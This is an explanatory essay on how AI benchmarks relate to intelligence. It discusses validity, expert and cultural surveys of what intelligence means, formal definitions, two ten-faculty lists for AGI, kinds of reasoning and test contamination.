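# Which mental abilities should count as intelligence when testing AI

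## What a test of intelligence stands for

In 1905 the French psychologists Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon published a scale of 30 short tests for schoolchildren in Paris, and psychologists have since used small tasks like these to judge abilities they cannot observe directly. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) similarly use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, to compare AI systems with each other or with people. Many benchmarks are named after a mental ability, such as reasoning, and some forecasters read a high score as a sign of intelligence in general. That can easily lead them to expect that AI will soon remake the economy or do great harm.

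Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI as broadly capable as a person. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) list ten faculties, or broad mental abilities such as memory and reasoning, that they think AGI would need. They define each faculty by what a system accomplishes, regardless of how it works internally. A system that can store a fact and retrieve it later has memory in this sense, whether the fact is stored in a database or in the numbers that make up a neural network.

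A benchmark score is usually a proxy, something people measure in place of what they want to know because they expect the two to rise and fall together. Climate scientists, for instance, use the width of tree rings to estimate rainfall in years before anyone kept records. A score can be a proxy for a mental ability or for a later event outside the test, and psychologists have separate names for how well it does each.

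### Two kinds of validity

Suppose a factory owner asks applicants to copy patterns with wooden blocks and calls the exercise a test of spatial ability. He wants to know who will be good at assembling machines a year from now. The test has predictive validity to the degree that its scores forecast a later outcome outside the test, such as how well the applicants assemble machines. It has construct validity to the degree that it measures the ability it is named after. A test can have one without the other. If the block test mostly rewards patience, it is a poor test of spatial ability, but it might still predict who will assemble machines well, since assembly takes patience too. Or it may be an excellent test of spatial ability and be useless for hiring telephone clerks.

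The example of the employer and his blocks comes from *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955), which set out the idea of construct validity at length. The paper also uses an imaginary test X to show why construct validity is harder to establish. Scores on X have a correlation of 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. That correlation is enough to show that X predicts sweating. But if someone claims that X measures proneness to anxiety, the tester has to collect other evidence, because X might measure academic ambition instead. A correlation of 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale supports the anxiety claim, and negligible correlations with social class and career aims count against the ambition explanation. Construct validity is judged from all such results together.

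### Reasoning, novelty and knowledge

Reasoning and novel problem-solving come up more than any other abilities in this report, and people often treat them as one. Reasoning is drawing conclusions that follow from the available facts or are well supported by them. Novel problem-solving is solving a problem without having learned a procedure for it.

Suppose a student has to prove that the sum of the first *n* fifth powers equals *n*²(*n*+1)²(2*n*²+2*n*−1)/12. She knows she can use mathematical induction, which means showing that the formula holds for 1, and that if it holds for any number, it also holds for the next. The algebra fills much of a page, and every line has to follow from the one before. The proof therefore takes plenty of reasoning but no new idea, because she knew from the start what to do.

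Suppose a puzzle has five lamps in a row, with the first, third and fifth lit. The player has to light all five using two unlabelled buttons that nobody explains. Pressing the left button turns off the three lit lamps, and pressing the right one then lights the second and fourth. The rules are now fairly plain, and pressing the left button again lights the other three lamps. Solving the puzzle takes hardly any inference, and a player could do it by pressing at random, but no learned procedure would have told anyone where to begin.

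Whether a task is novel depends on the solver as well as the task. The proof would be a novel problem for someone who had never learned induction, and the lamps would be routine for the electrician who wired them. Testers often do not know what an AI system has already encountered, because it learned from an enormous collection of text. If its training data includes test items or close copies of them, which is called contamination, a test of novel problem-solving can become a test of recall. Burnell and colleagues therefore want testers to keep their items private. They also say that automatic pattern matching would not normally count as reasoning. This is hard to reconcile with their rule of judging a system only by what it accomplishes, since a correct answer looks the same whether the system worked it out or recognized it.

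Psychologists call reasoning about unfamiliar problems, with little help from learned knowledge, fluid reasoning. It combines the two abilities. A harder version of the lamp puzzle, with ten buttons whose effects combine, would require fluid reasoning because the player would have to infer the wiring from a few presses. The counterpart of fluid reasoning is crystallized knowledge, the facts and skills a person has learned.

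The psychologist Raymond Cattell published the distinction between fluid and crystallized ability in 1943. Brown (2016), in *Hebb and Cattell*, shows from their letters that Cattell adopted and renamed what the Canadian psychologist Donald Hebb had called intelligence A and B. In Cattell's account, fluid ability grows until adolescence and then slowly declines. Crystallized ability consists of habits that a person first formed with the help of fluid ability and can now use without fresh insight, as a teacher uses induction twenty years after first puzzling over it. Cattell also held that intelligence tests at every age measure a mixture of the two, and that adults reach their best scores through crystallized ability. If he was right about adults, it is reasonable to worry that a machine trained on most of the internet also gets its best scores that way.

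The distinction survives in the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, the classification of human abilities behind most major intelligence tests today. The model has three levels. The top level is the general factor, the statistical dimension that accounts for the tendency of scores on different mental tests to rise and fall together. The middle level contains broad abilities, including fluid reasoning, crystallized knowledge, working memory and visual processing. Psychologists disagree on how many there are. *General Ability Level Moderates Cognitive–Achievement Relations for Mathematics* lists about eight, and *Cognitive–Mathematics Relations* gives 17. The bottom level contains more than 80 narrow abilities, such as deduction or associative memory. John Carroll and John Horn disagreed about the general factor, as McGrew (2023) explains in *Carroll's Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at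 30 Years*. Carroll put it at the top and thought it might reflect something biological, though he conceded that it could be a mathematical artifact. Horn denied that it was an ability at all. Those who accept the factor tend to find that reasoning contributes the most to it, according to *A Log File Analysis on the Validity of Partial Solutions*, which gives a tester who can measure only one ability some reason to choose reasoning.

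### Transformation and danger

The outcomes that forecasters care about have definitions of another kind. Transformative AI is AI whose effect on society is comparable to that of the agricultural or industrial revolution. The source of the wording is Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which he wrote for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving. His own phrase also allows for a transition "more significant than" those two. Because this leaves a great deal to judgment, he added a more detailed version, under which AI qualifies if it meets any one of these conditions:

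- It can do everything that human scientists do, without their help, in developing a technology that becomes the main driver of such a transition.
- It can do, at roughly the cost of human labor, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016 or earned more than half of the world's wages.
- It is itself the main driver, for example as a technology of surveillance or as autonomous weapons.

The threshold is very high. Karnofsky considered even policy changes worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year to be on a smaller scale. But his colleague Muehlhauser reports in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* that most people who come across the short definition misunderstand it. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) compares four other definitions and finds all of them somewhat ambiguous.

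A dangerous capability is an ability that could let an AI system, or a person using it, cause severe harm. Skill at breaking into computer networks is an obvious example. Burnell and colleagues place persuasion and deception under social cognition, the faculty for dealing with other people, and note that either could count as harmful depending on the context. They also distinguish what a system can do from its propensities, or what it tends to do. A test of ability covers only what the system can do.

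### From a score to an outcome

Someone forecasting whether AI will be transformative or dangerous needs an indicator that changes with the outcome, preferably ahead of it, but doesn't need a full definition of intelligence. Cronbach and Meehl give the thermometer as a precedent. People first judged heat by touch. Then they found that mercury expanded as things felt hotter, that different observers agreed on the reading, and that samples of one material melted at nearly the same mark each time. The theory explaining why mercury expands with heat came later. Similarly, psychologists first valued the Binet scale because children's scores tended to agree with their teachers' opinions.

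Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, would drop the concept of intelligence from the evaluation of AI altogether. They propose to measure generality, which they write as

*E*(*M*) = 𝔼ₜ∼Q[*f*ₘ(*t*)],

where *f*ₘ(*t*) is the success of model *M* on task *t*, on a scale from 0 to 1, and *Q* is the range of tasks with a weight for each. In words, generality is average success over many tasks. (They add a second measure, which is high when a model succeeds on the easier tasks and then fails cleanly beyond some level of difficulty, and low when its successes are scattered.) This avoids an old argument, but someone still has to choose *Q*. A forecaster who fills it with logic puzzles will get a different answer from one who fills it with office work, and the formula does not settle which of them has chosen well.

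The thermometer also had an advantage that AI forecasting lacks. Its users could check it against hot and cold things as often as they liked. Karnofsky counts two transitions of the relevant size in about ten thousand years, and AI brought about neither, so nobody can calculate a correlation between benchmark scores and transformation. Cronbach and Meehl describe a counselor in much the same position, who has to forecast how a client will behave in a situation for which the test has no record. The counselor has to reason from what the test measures. So does the forecaster, and the reasoning usually runs through three links:

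1. The test measures the faculty.
2. The faculty goes with general ability.
3. General ability brings the outcome.

The conclusion is weaker than any single link. A forecaster who gives 70 percent to each, assuming in each case that the earlier ones hold, can give the whole chain only about 34 percent. (This is the strength of the argument and not the probability of the outcome, which could also come about in some other way.)

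Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. A model's ability at mathematical reasoning, for example, cannot be measured directly as a person's height can, a comparison made in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles from leading conferences, warns that when construct validity is low, a high score may be irrelevant or even misleading. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 of them tests of capability, and compared the rankings. If the tests are valid, two reasoning benchmarks should rank the models more alike than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark do. Often they did not. The benchmarks may fail to isolate the abilities they are named for. Alternatively, models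 that reason better may also know more, in which case the tests could be valid and the two abilities hard to tell apart.

Two more practical problems affect this link. One is saturation, which occurs when the best systems score so high on a benchmark that it no longer separates them. The other is the harness, the software around a model during a test, which determines what the model sees, keeps and can do. Burnell and colleagues compare changing the harness to giving a person a calculator and concluding that the person has become more intelligent. If the harness allows internet searches, a test of memory for historical events becomes a test of searching.

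A high score on one faculty seems to indicate general ability because people's scores on different tests rise and fall together. Brown recounts that Hebb found an exception in a 30-year-old man who had lost part of his right temporal lobe to surgery for epilepsy. The man scored well above average on language tests and below average on tests without language. Hebb thought that an examiner who gave only the Stanford-Binet, a revision of Binet's scale, might have been convinced by the man's high score, manner and conversation that his intelligence was intact. Hebb concluded that a single composite score was useless for such patients and that each ability needed its own test. AI researchers who share that view report a cognitive profile, which lists a system's scores faculty by faculty instead of summing them. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gave GPT-5, a 2025 model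 from OpenAI, 7 points out of 10 for reasoning on unfamiliar problems and none out of 10 for storing new long-term memories. This case shows that an AI system can score well on reasoning and fail completely on another faculty, though it does not show that abilities in AI are unrelated in general.

The evidence that general ability predicts real-world outcomes also comes mostly from people. *A Log File Analysis* notes that intelligence predicts school grades and job performance, but researchers have observed those outcomes many thousands of times. Hendrycks and colleagues say that their score does not directly predict automation, and Burnell and colleagues think the relation between the faculties they describe and real-world performance still needs empirical work. Dhar and colleagues offer some early evidence against assuming such a relation. They found that people did not always prefer the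 answers of models that did better on ARC-AGI, a set of unfamiliar puzzles. But preference is very different from economic transformation, and a test that predicts preference poorly could still predict economic transformation fairly well.

AI may also have major effects without general ability. Karnofsky framed his definition to allow for this, imagining AI that speeds up a few important sciences but remains limited elsewhere, and AI that transforms society despite lacking many human abilities. Narrow AI can also be dangerous, since a system that excels at breaking into networks can do damage even if it does nothing else well. A forecaster who waits for high scores across every ability could therefore miss either the transformation or the danger.

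## Which abilities people count as intelligence

Anyone who wants to test general ability first needs a list of abilities, and one obvious source is experts. For *Survey of Expert Opinion on Intelligence and Aptitude Testing*, Snyderman and Rothman (1987) mailed a 48-question booklet to 1,020 members of scholarly organizations in September 1984, and 661 (65 percent) completed it. They drew 720 of the 1,020 from six groups whose members they expected to know testing broadly, such as school psychologists and specialists in educational measurement. The other 300 came from five groups with narrower knowledge, including 60 members of the Cognitive Science Society. Two thirds of the respondents had written at least one article or chapter on intelligence or testing. Snyderman and Rothman also telephoned 40 people who had not replied. Most said they had been too busy or felt unqualified, and on the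 questions that enough of them answered, their answers did not differ significantly from those of the respondents.

### What the experts ticked

The booklet listed 13 possible elements of intelligence. Respondents ticked every one they considered important and could write in others. They then marked which of the ticked elements the most common intelligence tests did not measure adequately.

| Element | Important (% of respondents) | Not adequately measured (% of those who called it important) |
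|---|---|---|
| Reasoning or abstract thinking | 99.3 | 19.9 |
| Solving problems | 97.7 | 27.3 |
| Capacity for acquiring knowledge | 96.0 | 42.2 |
| Memory | 80.5 | 12.7 |
| Adapting to the environment | 77.2 | 75.3 |
| Mental speed | 71.7 | 12.8 |
| Linguistic competence | 71.0 | 14.0 |
| Mathematical competence | 67.9 | 12.1 |
| General knowledge | 62.4 | 10.7 |
| Creativity | 59.6 | 88.3 |
| Acuity of the senses | 24.4 | 57.7 |
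| Goal-directedness | 24.0 | 64.1 |
| Achievement motivation | 18.9 | 71.7 |

More experts ticked reasoning than any other ability, which is good support for calling a reasoning test a test of part of intelligence. It is much weaker support for testing reasoning alone, because a psychologist who thinks reasoning makes up nine tenths of intelligence ticks the same box as one who thinks it makes up one tenth. The experts were almost as unanimous about the capacity to acquire knowledge, which a reasoning test can miss entirely.

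The answers also depended on what was on the list. It has no entry for novelty, and its entry for solving problems covers both routine problems, like the proof by induction, and unfamiliar ones, like the unexplained lamps. The survey therefore gives no direct support to the view that solving unfamiliar problems is the core of intelligence, though some respondents may have had such problems in mind. The list also has no entry for understanding other people. Respondents could add abilities they thought were missing, but no single addition came from more than 2 percent of them.

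Most experts thought the tests of the day measured reasoning well enough. They were much less satisfied with the tests' coverage of creativity, adaptation and the capacity to acquire knowledge. Snyderman and Rothman call the last of these results "somewhat troublesome" for supporters of testing. Someone who builds a test battery from what psychologists can already measure well will keep mathematics and general knowledge and drop adaptation, even though more experts thought adaptation was important than thought either of those was. AI researchers run the same risk when they assemble a battery from existing benchmarks.

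Few experts counted motivation as part of intelligence, but the experts as a group thought it affected test scores. On a scale from 1 to 4, they rated the importance of achievement motivation to test performance at 2.87 on average, and that of attentiveness at 3.39. They apparently saw motivation as the factory owner in the earlier example should see patience, as something that raises the score without being part of the ability. Few experts counted goal-directedness as part of intelligence either, though it may matter a good deal for how much harm a machine does.

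When Snyderman and Rothman asked whether psychologists and educators agree on which behaviors are intelligent, 53 percent of respondents thought so and 39.5 percent did not. Snyderman and Rothman note that this split is not itself a consensus. Respondents agreed more about the general factor. When asked how best to describe intelligence test results, 58 percent chose a general factor with narrower abilities beneath it, and 13 percent chose entirely separate faculties.

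### Experts in their own words

Experts give different answers when they define intelligence in their own words instead of choosing from a list. In 1921 the *Journal of Educational Psychology* published definitions from 14 leading investigators. Lewis Terman called intelligence "the ability to carry on abstract thinking", while Rudolf Pintner defined it as the ability to adapt to relatively new situations in life. Reasoning and dealing with novelty therefore had separate supporters six decades before Snyderman and Rothman left novelty off their list. According to the reference publisher EBSCO, some contributors also included qualities other than thinking and knowledge, such as perseverance.

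In 1986 the psychologists Robert Sternberg and Douglas Detterman asked 24 experts what intelligence is. *Human Abilities* (Sternberg and Kaufman, 1998) compares their answers with those from an earlier symposium. The ability to learn and the ability to adapt were prominent in both. The new theme in 1986 was metacognition, the ability to understand and control one's own thinking, though Sternberg and Kaufman note that Aristotle had already valued self-knowledge as a part of intelligence.

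Metacognition was not on the 1984 list either, and at most 2 percent of Snyderman and Rothman's respondents added it. Psychologists probably didn't change their minds within two years. The 24 contributors were different people, and they had room to write at length. People ticking boxes probably don't spend much time thinking about missing options. This is a reason to treat the 99.3 percent figure as an answer to one particular question, not as a measurement of how much of intelligence is reasoning.

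In 1923 the psychologist Edwin Boring proposed that intelligence is whatever intelligence tests test, which avoids having to choose which abilities count. Sternberg and Kaufman call this definition empty and circular, though they report that some investigators still used it in the 1990s. Applied to AI, this definition would let anyone who publishes a benchmark decide what intelligence is.

### What other people mean by the word

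Sternberg had also surveyed people with no training in psychology. In the first of three experiments in *People's Conceptions of Intelligence* (Sternberg and others, 1980), people in a college library, at a supermarket entrance and in a railroad station listed behaviors typical of intelligence or of a lack of it. In the second, experts and laypeople rated these behaviors. In the third, laypeople read descriptions of fictitious people and judged how intelligent they were. Experts and laypeople had similar pictures of an intelligent person and used them to judge themselves and others. People who described themselves in ways closer to that picture also tended to do better on an IQ test.

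The ratings fell into three groups, which Sternberg recounts in *Implicit Theories of Intelligence, Creativity, and Wisdom* (1985):

- Practical problem-solving, which includes reasoning logically and seeing all aspects of a problem.
- Verbal ability, such as speaking clearly and conversing well.
- Social competence, which includes accepting others for what they are, admitting mistakes and taking an interest in the world at large.

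Here reasoning is part of a broader practical ability, and social competence is a separate group. The experts' ratings fell into similar groups. So the lack of any social ability on Snyderman and Rothman's list probably reflects how they drew it up more than what experts believe.

It is less clear whether people count creativity as part of intelligence. For the 1985 paper, Sternberg asked 285 professors of art, business, philosophy and physics, and 30 laypeople, to rate how typical various behaviors were of an ideally intelligent, creative or wise person. Every group except the philosophers saw intelligence as closer to wisdom than to creativity. Most of the professors he wrote to did not reply, so the sample may be unusual. Still, the result fits the 1984 survey, in which fewer respondents ticked creativity than general knowledge.

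These studies mostly describe American opinion. Sternberg and Kaufman review research from elsewhere, including a study of Taiwanese Chinese by Yang and Sternberg that found five factors:

- a general cognitive factor, much like the one in Western tests
- interpersonal intelligence
- intrapersonal intelligence
- intellectual self-assertion
- intellectual self-effacement

None of the American lists include knowing when to show one's intelligence and when to hide it. But another study of Chinese conceptions, by Chen, found only verbal reasoning, nonverbal reasoning and rote memory. Sternberg and Kaufman suggest that the two studies may have differed in their methods, their dates or the groups of people they studied. Neither result can safely be taken as the view of Chinese people in general.

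The Luo of rural Kenya mainly use four concepts to describe intelligence. According to *The organisation of Luo conceptions of intelligence*, these appear to form two larger groups, social and emotional competence and cognitive competence. What counts as competence also depends on where people live. Sternberg and Kaufman describe a Kenyan village where many children have parasitic infections, and where a child who knows which herbs to take has an advantage. For *The relationship between academic and practical intelligence* (Sternberg, 2001), researchers tested 85 children aged 12 to 15 in a village in western Kenya on this kind of knowledge. An examiner from London would probably not think to test it, but using it is a way of adapting to one's environment, which more than three quarters of Snyderman and Rothman's experts called important.

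American psychologists value quick thinking and American tests reward it, but many cultures do not value speed, and some are suspicious of work done very fast. *Intelligence in Worldwide Perspective* (Sternberg, 2019) nevertheless concludes that people around the world share some core views of intelligence, including that it involves cognitive and social-emotional competence. There is thus a good case for including both reasoning and understanding other people on any list of abilities to test, though understanding other people is much easier to leave out of a benchmark.

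Which abilities people count as intelligence can affect who looks intelligent. Okagaki and Sternberg studied parents and teachers in San Jose, California. The teachers emphasized cognitive skills more than social ones, as did Asian and Anglo parents, while Latino parents tended to emphasize social competence. The closer a group of parents' idea of intelligence was to the teachers', the better that group's children did at school, without exception. Sternberg and Kaufman attribute this to teachers rewarding children whose upbringing matched the teachers' own idea of intelligence. The study compared only a few groups, so other differences between the families could also explain the pattern. But if Sternberg and Kaufman are even partly right, the children's results reflected the teachers' priorities as well as the children's abilities.

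### Definitions meant for machines

It is difficult to apply politeness or knowledge of herbs to a computer program. Researchers who want a single standard for people and machines have therefore often defined intelligence by success, without naming any faculties. The best-known definition of this kind is the one Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter published in 2007. They define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, where an agent is anything that acts on its surroundings and receives observations and rewards in return. They write it as

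Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over all environments μ that a computer could simulate. V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simple environments count for more. One that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one millionth.

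This is a possible way to choose the range of tasks and their weights, which Dhar and colleagues leave open. Legg and Hutter include every task and give simpler ones more weight. A person still influences the weights by choosing the programming language, because the length of a program depends on it. Nobody can calculate K exactly either, so the formula can guide the design of a test but can't be used as one. The weights are a more serious problem for a forecaster, because the formula gives almost no weight to an accountant's office, whose clients, software and tax law would take an enormous number of bits to describe.

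Goals are central to Legg and Hutter's definition, which measures how well an agent does once it has a goal. Only 24 percent of the experts in the 1984 survey ticked goal-directedness, but that doesn't contradict the definition. The experts were presumably thinking of a person's tendency to pursue goals, and an unambitious person can be very intelligent. Burnell and colleagues draw the same distinction between what a system can do and what it tends to do.

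The formula does not explicitly include novelty. If a programmer stored the best moves for many simple environments in an agent's memory, the agent would score well in them without working anything out. Gilles Gignac and Eva Szodorai make novelty part of their definition in *Defining intelligence* (2024). They define human intelligence as a person's maximal capacity to achieve novel goals successfully through perception and thought, and artificial intelligence as the same capacity in a system that works by computation. "Maximal" refers to the best a person or system can do, not their usual performance. Under this definition, the agent with the stored moves has achievement or expertise rather than intelligence, like a student who has memorized last year's exam.

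The definition fits Pintner's 1921 view better than Terman's. In practice, a tester who adopts it needs to know what a system has encountered before, which brings back the problem of contamination. Legg and Hutter's definition lets the tester ignore the system's past, but the tester may then count recall as intelligence.

Interest in novelty goes back to the early days of the term AGI. Burnell and colleagues recount that Legg coined the term in 2001, unaware that Mark Gubrud had used it in a 1997 paper. The book that took the term as its title described AGI as a system that solves many complex problems in many contexts and learns to solve new ones it did not know about when it was created. The description also included metacognition, since it required a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control.

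In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Chen (2026) compares six kinds of definition, including IQ scores, complex problem-solving, adaptation to an environment and the efficiency of learning. He argues that existing definitions are too centered on humans for a fair comparison with machines. He proposes defining intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately combined with the ability to benefit from the prediction. A century after the first symposium, there are still six candidates to compare, which suggests that researchers will not agree on a single definition soon.

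### Two lists of ten

Two recent groups have gone back to listing abilities, and each lists ten. Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They took their abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model of human intelligence because, they argue, humans are the only existing example of general intelligence and this model has the most evidence behind it. Burnell and colleagues drew on a wider range of research, including laboratory experiments, brain imaging and studies of patients. Eight of their ten faculties are building blocks, and the other two, problem solving and social cognition, use those building blocks together.

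The table matches the two lists by subject. Each list's ten abilities are in bold, and plain text shows where else a list covers the subject.

| Subject | Hendrycks and colleagues | Burnell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing and hearing | **Visual processing**, **auditory processing** | **Perception** |
| Producing text, speech or actions | Spread over writing, images and voice | **Generation** |
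| Knowing facts | **General knowledge** | Part of memory |
| Written language | **Reading and writing** | Split between perception and generation |
| Mathematics | **Mathematical ability** | Split between reasoning and problem solving |
| Drawing conclusions | Part of on-the-spot reasoning | **Reasoning** |
| Solving problems, including novel ones | **On-the-spot reasoning** | **Problem solving** |
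| Holding information in mind while using it | **Working memory** | Part of executive functions |
| Taking in new information | **Long-term memory storage** | **Learning** |
| Keeping and recalling information | **Long-term memory retrieval** | **Memory** |
| Focusing on what matters | Mentioned under other abilities | **Attention** |
| Planning and self-control | Planning is part of on-the-spot reasoning | **Executive functions** |
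| Knowing one's own limits | No ability of its own | **Metacognition** |
| Understanding other people | Spread over several abilities | **Social cognition** |
| Speed | **Speed** | Measured separately, across all faculties |

The two groups divide reasoning differently. Hendrycks and colleagues put deduction, planning and theory of mind (the ability to work out what others believe or want) under on-the-spot reasoning, which covers only problems that a solver cannot handle by relying on learned habits. Burnell and colleagues list reasoning as a separate ability and put fluid reasoning under problem solving. Two systems with equal "reasoning" scores, one on each list, may therefore have done quite different tasks. For example, Burnell and colleagues would count the proof by induction as reasoning, while Hendrycks and colleagues would be more likely to count it as mathematical ability.

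Hendrycks and colleagues leave out motor skills and touch because they want to measure the mind, not the quality of its sensors and limbs. They also leave out specialized knowledge with economic value because their target is a human-level mind, not a replacement for the workforce. They divide social ability among several categories, with empathy partly under general knowledge, recognition of facial emotions under visual processing, and theory of mind under reasoning. They concede that their examples are in English and not culturally neutral. The Luo might also object that a system could lose most of its social competence without losing all the abilities in any one category.

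Neither list has a separate category for creativity. Hendrycks and colleagues cover some of it under memory retrieval, where one task is to list as many uses of a pencil as possible. Burnell and colleagues omitted it for two reasons. A creative product is commonly thought to be both new and good, but whether something new is good is often a matter of taste, and both qualities may simply be features of intelligent behavior in general. They prefer to test the abilities that creativity draws on, such as switching between ways of thinking. People value creativity but have no good way to measure it, and much the same difficulty lies behind the 88.3 percent in the 1984 survey.

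Burnell and colleagues also treat speed separately, because it depends partly on an AI system's hardware and network connection, and a company could increase it by buying better chips. They still want testers to record speed for every faculty, since it affects how useful a system is. A program that books a flight in one minute is more useful than one that takes six hours, and a self-driving car has to notice a hazard in time. Hendrycks and colleagues count speed as an ability, as did the psychologists whose model they adopted.

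Burnell and colleagues exclude propensities from their list because they are not abilities. Propensities include a system's willingness to take risks and how far it shares human values. Burnell and colleagues consider them essential for deciding whether to deploy a system, and a forecaster assessing danger would need to add them to the list.

Burnell and colleagues include some abilities that a list of human abilities would not, such as control of a robot body. They also treat the perception of text as a separate ability, because language models receive text directly, while people can read only by sight or touch. They leave smell, touch and the sense of temperature out of the detailed list for now because it is unclear how much these senses matter for intelligent behavior.

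Existing tests have large gaps even for abilities the experts consider important. When Google DeepMind announced the framework in March 2026, Burnell and colleagues offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of the five faculties with the largest gaps in evaluation: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. The list included learning but not reasoning, although 96 percent of Snyderman and Rothman's experts had called the capacity to acquire knowledge important. A forecaster could easily come to rely on reasoning scores because there are more of them.

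### What agreement can settle

Snyderman and Rothman wrote of their own survey that "issues of fact are not settled via consensus." The experts they surveyed also had human beings in mind, and an ability can be unimportant for comparing people but decisive for a machine. Intelligence tests are useful because people differ. Nearly every adult can remember at noon a conversation from breakfast, so an employer would learn nothing from testing this ability. If everyone gets the same score, the scores cannot correlate with anything else, so the ability will not appear in a model that psychologists built from correlations. A machine, however, may lack it completely. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the systems they tested to people with amnesia, because users had to explain everything again in each new conversation.

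They did find this weakness with a model of human differences, because people vary in how well they memorize things and psychologists had included memory for that reason. People may not vary as noticeably in every ability a machine might lack, so such a model could leave some of those abilities out. Burnell and colleagues are in a somewhat better position, since experiments and studies of patients can reveal abilities that all healthy people share.

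Similarly, fewer than a quarter of the experts counted sensory acuity as part of intelligence, yet both AI lists include perception, and Hendrycks and colleagues devote two of their ten categories to it. Excluding acuity makes sense for people, since someone with poor eyesight can be a brilliant mathematician. Acuity is also narrower than perception, so the disagreement may be smaller than it looks. Almost 72 percent of the experts counted mental speed, but Burnell and colleagues took it off the list because in machines it depends so much on hardware. They think some other aspects of human cognition will probably also prove irrelevant to AI, and that AI will probably have abilities that people lack.

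When surveys find that people agree on which abilities count as intelligence, that agreement is evidence of what the word means. Chen judges definitions by four criteria that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap proposed for turning an everyday concept into a scientific one: similarity to the everyday concept, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity. Defining intelligence as the time a person needs to run 100 meters would be exact and simple, but it would have nothing to do with what people mean by the word. The surveys help to rule out definitions like this one. They also show that almost everybody would find a definition wrong if it left out reasoning.

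But similarity is only one of Carnap's four criteria, and he allowed considerable departures from ordinary usage where they made a concept more useful. People once used "fish" for almost anything that lived in the sea, including whales and seals. Zoologists adopted a narrower concept because they could make more true generalizations about the animals it covered. Similarly, a forecaster may have good reason to count an ability as intelligence if it predicts what AI does in the world, even if few psychologists call it intelligence.

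The overlap between the two AI lists is not much stronger as evidence, because both groups took most of their abilities from human psychology and so did not arrive at them independently. It also means little that both lists have ten abilities, since each group could have merged or split a few categories. *The Search for the Elusive Basic Processes Underlying Human Intelligence* argues more generally that no empirical test can show a set of mental processes to be the basic ones. If so, nobody can prove that Burnell and colleagues chose the right eight building blocks.

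A list can still be useful without being basic, and Burnell and colleagues present theirs as a hypothesis. They expect that a system with a significant weakness in any of the ten faculties will probably be unable to do some real-world tasks that most people can do. Evidence could count against this. If a system scored very poorly on attention but still did everything most office workers do, there would be little reason to keep attention on the list for office work, however many experts had voted for it.

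## Reasoning and how it is tested

The experts Snyderman and Rothman surveyed could tick "reasoning or abstract thinking" without saying which kind of reasoning they meant. A test maker has to decide which kind to test, because reasoning includes deduction, induction and abduction, and some of these are harder to score than others.

Deduction means drawing a conclusion that has to be true if the premises are. If every ferry to an island stops at nightfall, and night has fallen, then no ferry to the island is running. Mathematical induction is also deduction, despite its name. A benchmark can test deduction by giving a model premises and a conclusion and having it answer whether the conclusion follows. A computer can mark the answer instantly, but a model that guesses will be right half the time. A stricter benchmark requires a proof and uses a program to check every line.

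Induction goes from particular cases to a general rule. A visitor who finds the island's shop closed on four Mondays concludes that it closes every Monday, and could be wrong. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Truly Assessing Fluid Intelligence of Large Language Models through Dynamic Reasoning Evaluation*, test this kind of inference by showing a model pairs of grids. The same hidden rule changes the first grid into the second in every pair, for example by moving an object to the left. The model has to find the rule and apply it to a new grid, and it scores only if the whole grid is right. For each of their 36 tasks, they wrote one program that generates grids and another that computes the answers. This lets them produce new items whenever they need them and make an item harder without changing the rule, for example by moving the object 30 squares instead of one. A problem with any such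 item is that several rules may fit the examples, but the test maker accepts only one.

Abduction means choosing the explanation that best accounts for what someone has observed. If the shop is dark on a Wednesday and the shopkeeper's boat is gone, she has probably gone to the mainland. A benchmark can offer several explanations and give a point for the best one, but somebody has to decide which is best, and a thief could have taken the boat. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) observe in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* that deduction has dominated research on reasoning in AI, and this difficulty may be one reason why. Doctors rely heavily on abduction when they diagnose patients, so a high score on a typical reasoning benchmark may be weak evidence that a model would be good at diagnosis.

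### How models came to reason at length

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it does a limited amount of computation for each. If it has to answer a long problem immediately, it can't write down intermediate results to use later. Around 2022, researchers found that models often did better if they wrote out the steps before the answer, which is called a chain of thought. Sometimes adding "Let's think step by step" to the question was enough.

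Good examples of written-out reasoning are scarce and expensive, as Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) note in *The Illusion of Thinking*. Developers therefore turned to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind of text that led to right answers. This works for any problem whose answer a program can check, including much of mathematics and programming. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, were early examples. These systems, called reasoning models, may write many pages before they answer.

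This training and benchmarks both suit problems whose answers a program can check, so benchmark scores may well rise faster than a model's ability to reason about other problems. If the program checks only the final answer, a bad step that happens to lead to the right answer earns the same reward as a good one.

### Right answers from recall

The main threat to the construct validity of a reasoning test is that a right answer may come from recall. The simplest case is contamination, where a model's training data includes the test problems. Shojaee and colleagues found signs of this in model results on the AIME, a yearly American mathematics contest. People did better on the 2025 contest than on the 2024 one, so the 2025 problems were probably no harder. But the models did worse on the 2025 problems, perhaps because their training data included the 2024 ones.

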